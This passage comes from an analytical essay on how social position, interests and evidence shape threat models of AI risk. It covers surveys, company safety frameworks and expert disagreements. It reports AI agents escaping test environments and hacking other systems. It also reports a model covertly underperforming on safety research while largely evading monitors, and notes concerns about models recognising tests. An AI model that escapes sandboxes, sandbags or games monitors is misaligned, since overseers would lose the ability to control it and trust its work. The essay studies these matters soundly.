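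Some members of the community have worried about its recruitment methods. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that university clubs, retreats and workshops have an incentive to get people working on AI safety without checking whether the arguments are sound. It adds that many of the organisers are not experts in machine learning or safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the community may have lost some of academia's strengths by building its own intellectual world outside universities.

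These accounts show that the safety community had the means to change people's minds, but not how often it did. Ahmed and colleagues did not study the ethics community in depth. Academic fields in general have favourite books, influential supervisors and funders with preferences, so researchers would have to compare the safety community with another field to show that it puts unusual pressure on its members.

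### The charge of ideology and privilege

Some critics go further and argue that fear of existential risk reflects the ideology and privilege of those who hold it. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, that had gained alarming influence over AI research.

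In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping movements, which they called TESCREAL after their initials. They include effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces the paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The paper's subtitle links AGI to eugenics and a promise of utopia. According to a summary by Globaia, these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, and many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideas.

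The argument from privilege is more directly about social position. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes critics who say that members of the elite are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else suffers first. In their view, biased hiring software or a false match in a police database will probably never affect the elite, so the only AI danger that feels personal to them is one that threatens all of humanity.

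If this is right, people with more privilege should fear existential risk more, all else being equal. The available evidence is thin and doesn't clearly support this prediction. Grace and colleagues found higher extinction estimates among researchers with first degrees from Asia, but this is at most weak evidence against the prediction, because a degree from Asia is a poor indicator of wealth and the survey covered AI researchers in general. A proper test would compare people inside and outside the safety community who differ in income, race and experience of discrimination.

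Defenders of the safety community reply that the charge does not refute their arguments. The argument that people may lose control of AI could be right whether a white man from Oxford or a poor woman from Nairobi makes it. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers inside and outside the community consider preventing AI catastrophes worthwhile whatever one thinks of transhumanism. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Gebru and Torres, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative.

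The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. People who warn of disasters, he says, annoy those whose interests are at stake, and so attract attacks on their character and motives. He thinks decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

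That exception matters for AI because an estimate such as a 15% chance of catastrophe depends partly on the forecaster's judgment, whereas anyone can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it. If forecasters owe their careers, friends and income to a community that expects catastrophe, that is relevant to how much weight their estimate deserves, although it does not show that the estimate is too high. Price's principle also has a weakness, which is that people can imagine a great many disasters, and a very low bar does not help them choose which to study first.

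Price's main example shows how quickly a person's role may affect a decision about risk. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts of its booster rockets, warned that the cold could make the seals fail. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected angrily, and the managers "put their management hats on" and overruled the engineers. Selection cannot explain the reversal, because the same managers had agreed with the engineers hours before. But they may have given in to an important customer without changing their view of the danger.

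Critics can also make the same charge against any community, including their own. Ethics researchers build careers on studying present harms, and some people in the safety community have dismissed their complaints as arguments about status. Price was academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Ahmed has worked at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences. If social position were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit the beliefs of everyone in this debate. Gebru and Torres could answer that some positions distort judgment more than others, and that a rich, uniform community is more at risk than a poorer, more varied one. That may be true, but to show it they would need to measure errors as well as list the community's members and ideas.

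Finally, critics may be assuming two camps that do not exist. Bristow and colleagues call the usual picture a caricature, because people hold many combinations of views about how capable AI is, who controls its development and which harms deserve attention. Members of both supposed camps want stronger regulation and do not trust technology companies to police themselves. Bristow and colleagues do find real differences, above all over how likely rogue agents are. They also think that differences in values may come partly from people's backgrounds and relative privilege, which concedes some of the critics' point.

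In their description of the stereotypes, the typical ethics researcher holds developers responsible because developers have choices, while the typical safety researcher thinks competition between companies and countries leaves developers little room to choose. This complicates the link between community and blame, because people who fear rogue agents may attribute the danger to structural pressures, while people who worry about social injustice may blame particular firms.

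### Selection or socialisation?

If a survey found that most people in AI safety jobs fear rogue agents and few people elsewhere do, selection alone could produce that pattern.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 computing graduates already fear rogue agents. Half of those 100 take jobs in AI safety, as do 2% of the other 900, so the field gains 68 people, 50 of them worried. About 74% of the people in the field then fear rogue agents, compared with about 5% of the 932 graduates who went elsewhere, even though nobody changed their mind because of their job.

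The gap is so large because the worried graduates were 25 times as likely to join. Among all graduates, the odds of being worried were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 25 gives odds of 25 to 9 in the field, so 74% of the people in it were worried. A rare belief can therefore become the majority view in a small profession if it strongly affects who applies or who gets hired.

Socialisation could produce the same field. Suppose the 68 recruits were a random sample of the graduates, about seven of them worried, and their new colleagues then persuaded 43 of the rest. The field would again have 50 worried people out of 68, and nobody could tell from a survey taken that day which process had produced it.

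Repeating the survey every year would not necessarily help, because a survey of only current staff can show almost the same trend whether unworried people change their minds or leave. Suppose that, in the field that selection produced, nine of the 18 unworried people come to agree with their colleagues. The share who are worried rises from 74% to 87%. If those nine instead feel out of place and leave, it rises to 85%.

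Ahmed's material suggests that both selection and socialisation are at work. The imaginary student is selected in that she cares about the ethics of AI before she joins anything, but she is also socialised, because she learns from the group's books and forums to think about it in terms of existential risk. Ahmed also says that the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made many sceptics on the fringes of the community suddenly very concerned. They may have been responding to evidence from the new technology, though the publicity and their friends' reactions could also have influenced them.

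To separate the two processes, researchers would need to survey students before they join a club or choose a career, and keep surveying them for several years, including those who never join and those who leave. They should ask for the probability of each of several dangers rather than a single yes or no, because someone who already fears rogue agents can still become much more afraid of them, or less worried about everything else.

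Even then, students who join might have been about to change their minds anyway. A safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could solve this by holding a lottery among them. Winners and losers would be alike on average beforehand, so a later difference in their beliefs would be due to the fellowship or what it led to. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share who fear rogue agents, the study would need about 170 people in each group. A small programme would have to combine several years of applicants.

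A difference would show that the fellowship changed minds, but it might have done so with good arguments. To check, the organisers could randomly assign half of the winners to a version of the course in which the strongest critics of the rogue-agent model also taught. If worry rose much more in the usual course than in this version, the usual course was probably persuading people partly by leaving out the other side. If worry rose equally in both, the arguments would be a more likely explanation. An AI ethics programme could run the same experiment by adding defenders of the rogue-agent model as teachers.

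## What companies, governments and campaigners name as the danger

Nobody has run such experiments yet, but organisations publish documents about the dangers they take seriously. Douglas's original theory was about institutions, so these documents are a reasonable place to look for a link between an organisation's position and its threat model. Lawyers and press officers may have edited them, though, and an organisation can publish a warning that few of its staff believe.

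### Three manifestos

The sharpest contrasts appear in texts written to persuade. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three groups. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people who warn that AI could end humanity. Investor Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. The research philosophy of DAIR, Gebru's institute, represents critical scholars, who focus on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias.

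In each text, Oldenburg and Papyshev examined what future the writers want or fear, who they think should hold power, what role they give to science and technology, and how far they think people can still change AI's course.

MIRI expects a superintelligent system with the wrong goals to wipe out humanity, and wants governments to agree on a global "off switch" for development. Andreessen fears stagnation and regulation. He sees entrepreneurs as the source of progress and trusts free markets to spread the benefits. DAIR wants researchers to plan their work with the communities it affects and pay those who take part. It also believes that refusing to build a harmful system can be the right choice.

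Andreessen is close to a textbook individualist and DAIR to a textbook egalitarian. MIRI is harder to place because it fears a global, irreversible catastrophe, as egalitarians do, but proposes central control, which is a hierarchist's remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev did not use grid and group, so these categories were applied afterwards.

Oldenburg and Papyshev selected the three groups because each assesses AI risk differently, and then picked prominent members that publish manifestos, so their comparison was bound to find separate camps. They did not select for views on who should hold power, so it is slightly more informative that each fear came with a different view on that, but three texts cannot show how common these combinations are. Documents that nobody chose to represent a camp would be better evidence. They cite one study of such documents, Bakiner (2023), which analysed 302 responses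 to the European Union's draft AI Act and found that different kinds of stakeholder described the problem differently.

Their main conclusion is that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the writers' own remedy. That seems too strong, since writers who say a remedy could change the future do not think that future is inevitable.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also looked at government policy. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI treated very capable systems as the danger, using the amount of computation behind a system to trigger oversight. The order that replaced it in 2025 called on the country to "act decisively to retain global leadership", so the danger became falling behind. The politics of the federal government's leaders explain this shift better than the government's place in society, which was the same in both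 years.

But the second administration later changed its emphasis too. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 advocated steps similar to his proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. The president had not changed, so new evidence or public pressure is a more likely cause than ideology.

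### A tally of seven documents

Companies and regulators also publish rules, which commit them to more than a manifesto does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) are voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from the companies' own models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company complies with Californian and European law.

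The other three documents come from outside the companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In November 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported the case in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

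No published study appears to have sorted these documents by threat model, so the table is an original and rough tally. It counts a document as naming a threat model if the document lists that kind of harm among the risks to consider, and as acting on it if the document also includes a specific test, safeguard or limit for that harm, however weak.

| Document | Misuse | Rogue agents | Structural harm |
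|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | Acted on | Acted on | Acted on in part |
| OpenAI, voluntary framework | Acted on | Acted on | No category of its own |
| OpenAI, legal framework | Acted on | Acted on | No category of its own |
| Google DeepMind, voluntary framework | Acted on | Acted on | No category of its own |
| EU code of practice | Acted on | Acted on | Named |
| International AI Safety Report | Named | Named | Named |
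| Public Citizen lawsuit | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The lawsuit leaves unclear which danger the nonprofits mean. According to Claims Journal, they cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings could mean rogue agents or catastrophic misuse, and a halt to development would address both. The nonprofits are much clearer that they blame the companies, since they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, which make the companies' conduct the issue.

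The other six documents all name both misuse and rogue agents, and give little support to either side of the public argument over which matters more. They differ over structural harm. The international report covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The EU code mentions concentration of power among the risks that developers should consider, but requires every developer to assess only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

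Anthropic comes closest to acting on a structural danger. One of its thresholds covers AI that could automate the work of top research teams, and so might threaten international security or disrupt "the global balance of power". A model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation had plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

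The company's plans for that point include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work and more tests of its models' behaviour. These could stop a thief, a disloyal employee or a rogue system, but they would do little about the balance of power if everything worked and the company itself became extremely powerful. Anthropic does recommend that the whole industry restrict even chief executives' ability to get around the rules on internal use. It also promises to delay its own development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though only while the lead lasts. That promise responds directly to competition, which is why the entry in the table is "in part".

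The dangers a company appears to name depend on which of its documents is read. OpenAI (2026) included "workforce and economic transition" in its public policy agenda in June, and Anthropic writes that its research on societal impacts deals with concerns outside its safety policy. Both companies name structural harms, but outside the rules that can delay a product.

### What the companies would gain

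If material interest shapes which dangers AI companies name, they would favour dangers that technical work can fix, because they employ the people who do that work and can keep selling the product afterwards. They would also favour dangers that make the product sound powerful, and say less about those whose remedy is a smaller company or a slower market.

The tally fits these predictions well. So does OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The announcement warns of a danger, but customers who want to test their own defences could also read it as an advertisement.

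Independent experts with no AI product to sell drafted the EU code, yet it requires much the same assessments as the companies' own policies. Companies took part in the consultations and may have influenced the experts. If they didn't, something besides material interest must explain why structural harm gets so little attention in these rules.

Legal duty is one possible explanation for which dangers a company names. OpenAI's two frameworks allow a rough test, because the company wrote one voluntarily and the other to satisfy the law. In the voluntary framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) praises that framework's prominent treatment of misaligned models inside the company but criticises the proposed safeguards as inadequate. In the legal framework, OpenAI uses the EU code's four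 categories, so it adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and gives loss of control its own category. It describes its approach to manipulation, and most of its risk levels for loss of control, as still "exploratory". The law seems to have led OpenAI to list these dangers before it had settled how to measure them.

Legal definitions may also help keep structural harm out of threat models. OpenAI must consider severe harms, including those in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A cyberattack can meet that test, but the gradual loss of a million jobs at thousands of firms does not, because it isn't a single incident.

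But companies also influenced the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. If companies left structural harm out of their early frameworks because it suited them, legislators may have copied the omission, and the companies could now present it as complying with the law.

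The other possible explanation is that companies focus on dangers a single company can control. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice make a weapon, and can block the answers if it does. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of this kind, which was to develop an internal method that would find at least as many ways around the company's weapons safeguards as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. The company set a deadline of January 2027 and finished in October 2026. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will raise unemployment, which also depends on employers, competitors and governments.

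This explanation is plausible, but it is convenient for companies. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with separate lists of what it would do alone and what the whole industry should do. It justified loosening the commitment with a structural argument about incentives, saying that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

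So companies can have an interest in the structural threat model when it attributes the danger to competition. The argument may still be correct, since a lone pause could leave the field to careless developers. But the interest hypothesis becomes hard to test on documents alone, because it can explain a company's emphasis on structural harm as well as its silence about it.

### Admissions and sacrifices

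What people say and do against their own interests is a better test. If self-interest determined what companies publish, we would expect them to hide misconduct by their own models unless it made the models look impressive or someone else was likely to reveal it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as a sign of growing risk. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, and that the European Commission was planning formal investigations. Disclosure therefore hurt the companies, but it is weak evidence against self-interest as a motive, because the victims could have gone public anyway and the hacks also showed that the companies' models were capable.

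A later admission is harder to explain as self-interest. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed this, so outsiders would probably have struggled to find it. The finding was also poor advertising for the model. OpenAI may have hoped to earn trust by being open, but the simplest explanation is that some of its staff thought the finding mattered.

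Companies may still be too lenient in judging how serious such findings are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in the company's models is low. It also lists weaknesses in that argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, checked a different part of the report with access to confidential data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. METR also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

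That small disagreement is in the direction we would expect from self-interest, since crossing a threshold brings demands for more safeguards. But one case cannot establish a pattern, and people will also disagree honestly about a threshold that depends on judgment. Anthropic evidently recognises the risk of bias. Its policy bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and calls for reviewers whose income does not depend entirely on pleasing AI companies.

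Both companies have also accepted costs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Delaying a product usually costs money, so a company that talked about danger only as marketing would have little reason to do it.

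However, the pause applies only to general release, and a company can go on developing models that it does not sell. Amodei still considers a halt to development "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposes laws that would limit, among other things, how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and these laws would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

He also writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice. He presents this as a way to raise standards across the industry, and it may work, but a visible sacrifice can also benefit the company by attracting talented staff. A pause that continued for months while competitors released better models would be stronger evidence than one less than a week old in early December.

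### One employer, different conclusions

People within the same company can disagree. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed. He personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety reported both men's views in its newsletter *AISN #81*.

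The two had the same employer, so that cannot explain why one left and the other stayed. It is also hard to see how working for Anthropic could have made Hubinger play down the danger overall, since his estimate for a ten-year period was twice the 5% median that Grace and colleagues found when they surveyed AI researchers with no such time limit. The UCL survey also found little difference between industry and university researchers in how often they named existential risk.

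Coxon and Hubinger agreed that extinction was a serious possibility. They seem to have disagreed about whether the company was making it more or less likely, and so about whether a worried person should work there. If position affects beliefs inside AI companies, it may affect this judgment more than it affects which threat model people hold. Someone who earns a living at a company has a strong motive to believe that their presence helps. The belief may still be true, because a company without people like Hubinger might well be more dangerous.

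Bengio took the opposite view in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October. He works outside these companies, so he had no salary there to lose. But he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safe AI and might want to hire some of those who leave. Like a company leader's advice to stay, his advice may therefore be linked to his position.

Resignations like Coxon's can also distort later surveys of a company's staff, because the remaining staff may seem more confident in its leaders even though nobody has changed their mind. To correct for this, researchers would have to question former employees too. Anthropic's policy makes that easier by ruling out contracts that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

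## What experts disagree about when they argue over AI risk

Coxon and Hubinger both thought AI might cause human extinction, but disagreed about what to do. Many other experts disagree about whether the danger is real, and their arguments may help show where their threat models come from. If threat models only expressed their holders' values, opponents would agree about what AI is likely to do and disagree about whether that would be bad.

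### Reasons given on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews, often about science and technology. For each guest, two models independently extracted conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them, and a third model combined the results. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with four to seven premises each.

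The method sorts premises into five types. A factual premise is about the present or past. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks, argued that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. A forecast is about the future, such as LeCun's expectation that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. A causal premise is about how one thing affects another. LeCun thinks these assistants would block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. A definitional premise is about what a term covers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligent AI, described such control as a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. An evaluative premise is a judgment about what is good or bad, and here the two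 men agree that extinction is unacceptable.

They disagree about a forecast, that AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. They also disagree about a causal claim, that many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. Koçak and colleagues found a more basic disagreement, over whether the history of countermeasures applies to a danger that allows no second chance, and classed it as factual. That label is debatable, because both men could accept the same history and still disagree about whether it is a good guide to the future.

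Koçak and colleagues then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on three topics, including conclusions from guests who had never met. To avoid counting one dispute several times, they separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once the speakers settled a root disagreement. The table gives the share of root disagreements of each type, with the share expected if people disagreed about every type of premise equally often in brackets. For values in the debate on relationships, the first figure covers all disagreements, not only root ones.

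| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. Values and definitions accounted for a larger share of the disagreements about AI and human relationships. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argued that such software can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not contest her measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good she was trying to measure. The contrast with existential risk is uncertain because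 only 65 optimistic or pessimistic conclusions dealt with relationships, and values and definitions did not exceed their expected shares by a statistically significant amount.

These are also only the reasons that one podcast's guests gave in public. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, and the language models filled them in by assuming that each argument was meant to be coherent. This method can recover a value that an argument needs, but not one that only made the speaker find the argument convincing. For example, a guest who dislikes regulation might talk only about how slowly AI is advancing, and the analysis would record the forecast but miss the dislike of regulation.

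Two doctoral students checked the extraction of arguments and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. But they compared the chains with summaries that language models had written, so they could have missed errors in the summaries. They also did not check the later step, in which models decided what two speakers disagreed about.

The comparison was between optimists and pessimists about the same danger, so it doesn't explain why one person worries most about extinction and another about jobs. Values may matter more to that difference. In the Norwich survey, residents' worldviews were more often related to whether they found a danger acceptable than to how many people they thought it killed.

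### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited, how far they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers tended to form two clusters. Experts in one cluster tended to think that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Experts in the other tended to think that advanced systems would develop a drive for self-preservation and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

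This divide is mostly about what AI systems will be like, which fits the podcast results. But most of Field's statements were about that subject, so the survey had little chance of finding a divide over equality or authority. Answers to the most clearly moral statement, that some AI systems may have a welfare people should care about, were nearly unrelated to answers to the others.

The clusters are also groups of beliefs, not of people. Seventy-seven percent of the experts agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. So at least 20% agreed with both statements, although the statements belong to opposite clusters.

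AI safety researchers agreed least that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. They made up only 9.3% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field did the research.

Field also measured how well the experts knew ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, or about 5% of the variance. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the term for methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Fifteen percent of the experts familiar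 with it thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some sceptics may simply not know the research. It is just as possible that people who are already worried seek it out. Knowing the vocabulary may also reflect contact with the AI safety community more than an understanding of its arguments. About half the experts expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, though most of them barely knew the technical term for the idea.

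The few safety researchers might even account for the whole correlation. Suppose they scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, which Field measured from 0 to 4, and that the standard deviation of those scores was 1.3. Given how strongly they rejected the idea that the risks are overstated, including them would produce a correlation of about −0.23 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other experts. Calculating the correlation without them would show whether they account for it.

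A small experiment within the survey bears on whether ignorance lowers concern. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four passages to read. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the effect was not statistically significant. If sceptics were unconcerned only because they hadn't heard the arguments, the warnings should have had more effect. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and reading a short excerpt is not enough to learn a subject.

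### Eight weeks of argument

Much longer exposure did not bring opponents' views closer together either. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to settle in advance what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

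The sceptics began by reading the case for worrying about AI. Over eight weeks, members of the two groups debated online and held one-to-one video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the policy response to AI that spring, not to the sceptics' arguments.

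Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their disagreement. Neither kind of forecaster had a clearly better record, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from an earlier tournament.

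Such stubbornness is common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) covered 29 scholars who had completed 13 adversarial collaborations. Only about 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, while 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. The AI forecasters had less reason to change their minds, since they mostly exchanged arguments and saw little new evidence.

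Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about separate routes to disaster. Unusually, the same people gave probabilities for both rogue agents and misuse. The table shows each group's median estimate for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes human extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
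| Misuse of AI causes a large drop in human well-being | 2% | 4% |

How much the worried group and the sceptics disagreed depended on the threat, and they disagreed most about rogue agents. The worried group's estimate for intentional extinction by AI was 600 times the sceptics', but its estimate for extinction through misuse was only about 17 times theirs. The sceptics gave the higher estimate for a large drop in well-being through misuse. They also thought misuse slightly more likely than a rogue system to end humanity.

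The two groups also disagreed about timing. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450. The worried group saw a 40% chance that the next thousand years would bring at least one severe outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance.

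The participants searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a controlled setting. Yet learning the answer would, on average, remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example pair, the sceptic's estimate was 0.2% and the worried participant's was 22.9%. A "yes" would increase their disagreement, because the worried participant would move up to 30.5% and the sceptic would hardly move. A "no", which both thought more likely, would bring the worried participant down to 19.4%.

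The median sceptic gave "yes" a 1% chance. That looks low now that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed escapes from test environments, although an escape alone would not demonstrate all three abilities.

Apart from that, each group expected to learn most from its own side. Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would by then put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe. If they did, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

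Identity-protective cognition could produce this pattern, since people would be following their own group. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants took a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. We cannot tell from the forecasts which explanation is right, because they record whose opinions would move a participant but not why.

The participants mostly explained their deeper differences in terms of evidence. Sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments rarely hold up in practice. Worried participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI, and some pointed to the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

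Each side also thought the other's outcome needed too many steps. In an invented example, a sceptic who thinks catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with an independent 30% chance, gets about a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. A worried participant who thinks survival requires three things to go right, each with an independent 70% chance, gets about a 34% chance of survival, and so a 66% chance of catastrophe. People can therefore reach very different estimates depending on which outcome they think needs a special explanation.

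Rosenberg and colleagues call these "worldview disagreements", but they are about what counts as good evidence, not how to organise society. Training could explain some of them. Superforecasters made their reputations on short-term questions, which stayed open for an average of 214 days in one large tournament. Over such periods, it is often safe to predict little change. AI safety researchers spend much of their time on systems that do not exist yet, so theory may be all they have. The project cannot test this explanation because it recruited people for their opposing estimates and did not trace how they had reached them.

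### Can values produce a disagreement about facts?

Koçak and colleagues argue that accounts based on worldview and moral values would not have predicted their results. They also cite the adversarial collaboration as independent evidence that moral conflict does not drive the dispute. Both studies count against the simplest version of the moral conflict explanation, in which opponents expect the same future and disagree only about whether they like it.

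According to cultural cognition theory, though, values shape factual beliefs, so Kahan would expect opponents to argue about forecasts and causes. Hardly anyone wants more floods, for example, so an analysis of climate arguments would probably also find people disagreeing about how much the planet will warm and what the warming will do. Yet in Kahan's survey, Americans' concern about the climate differed sharply by worldview. What people argue about is therefore weak evidence about why they believe their side.

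To test cultural cognition on AI, researchers would have to measure experts' worldviews before mentioning AI, then ask about the claims on which the experts disagree, such as whether AI will improve gradually and whether people could recover from a serious failure. With about 200 experts, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, the average that Lord cites for egalitarianism. A correlation of zero among 1,000 experts would be strong evidence against the theory, because worldview would then be unlikely to explain even half a percent of the variance in their answers.

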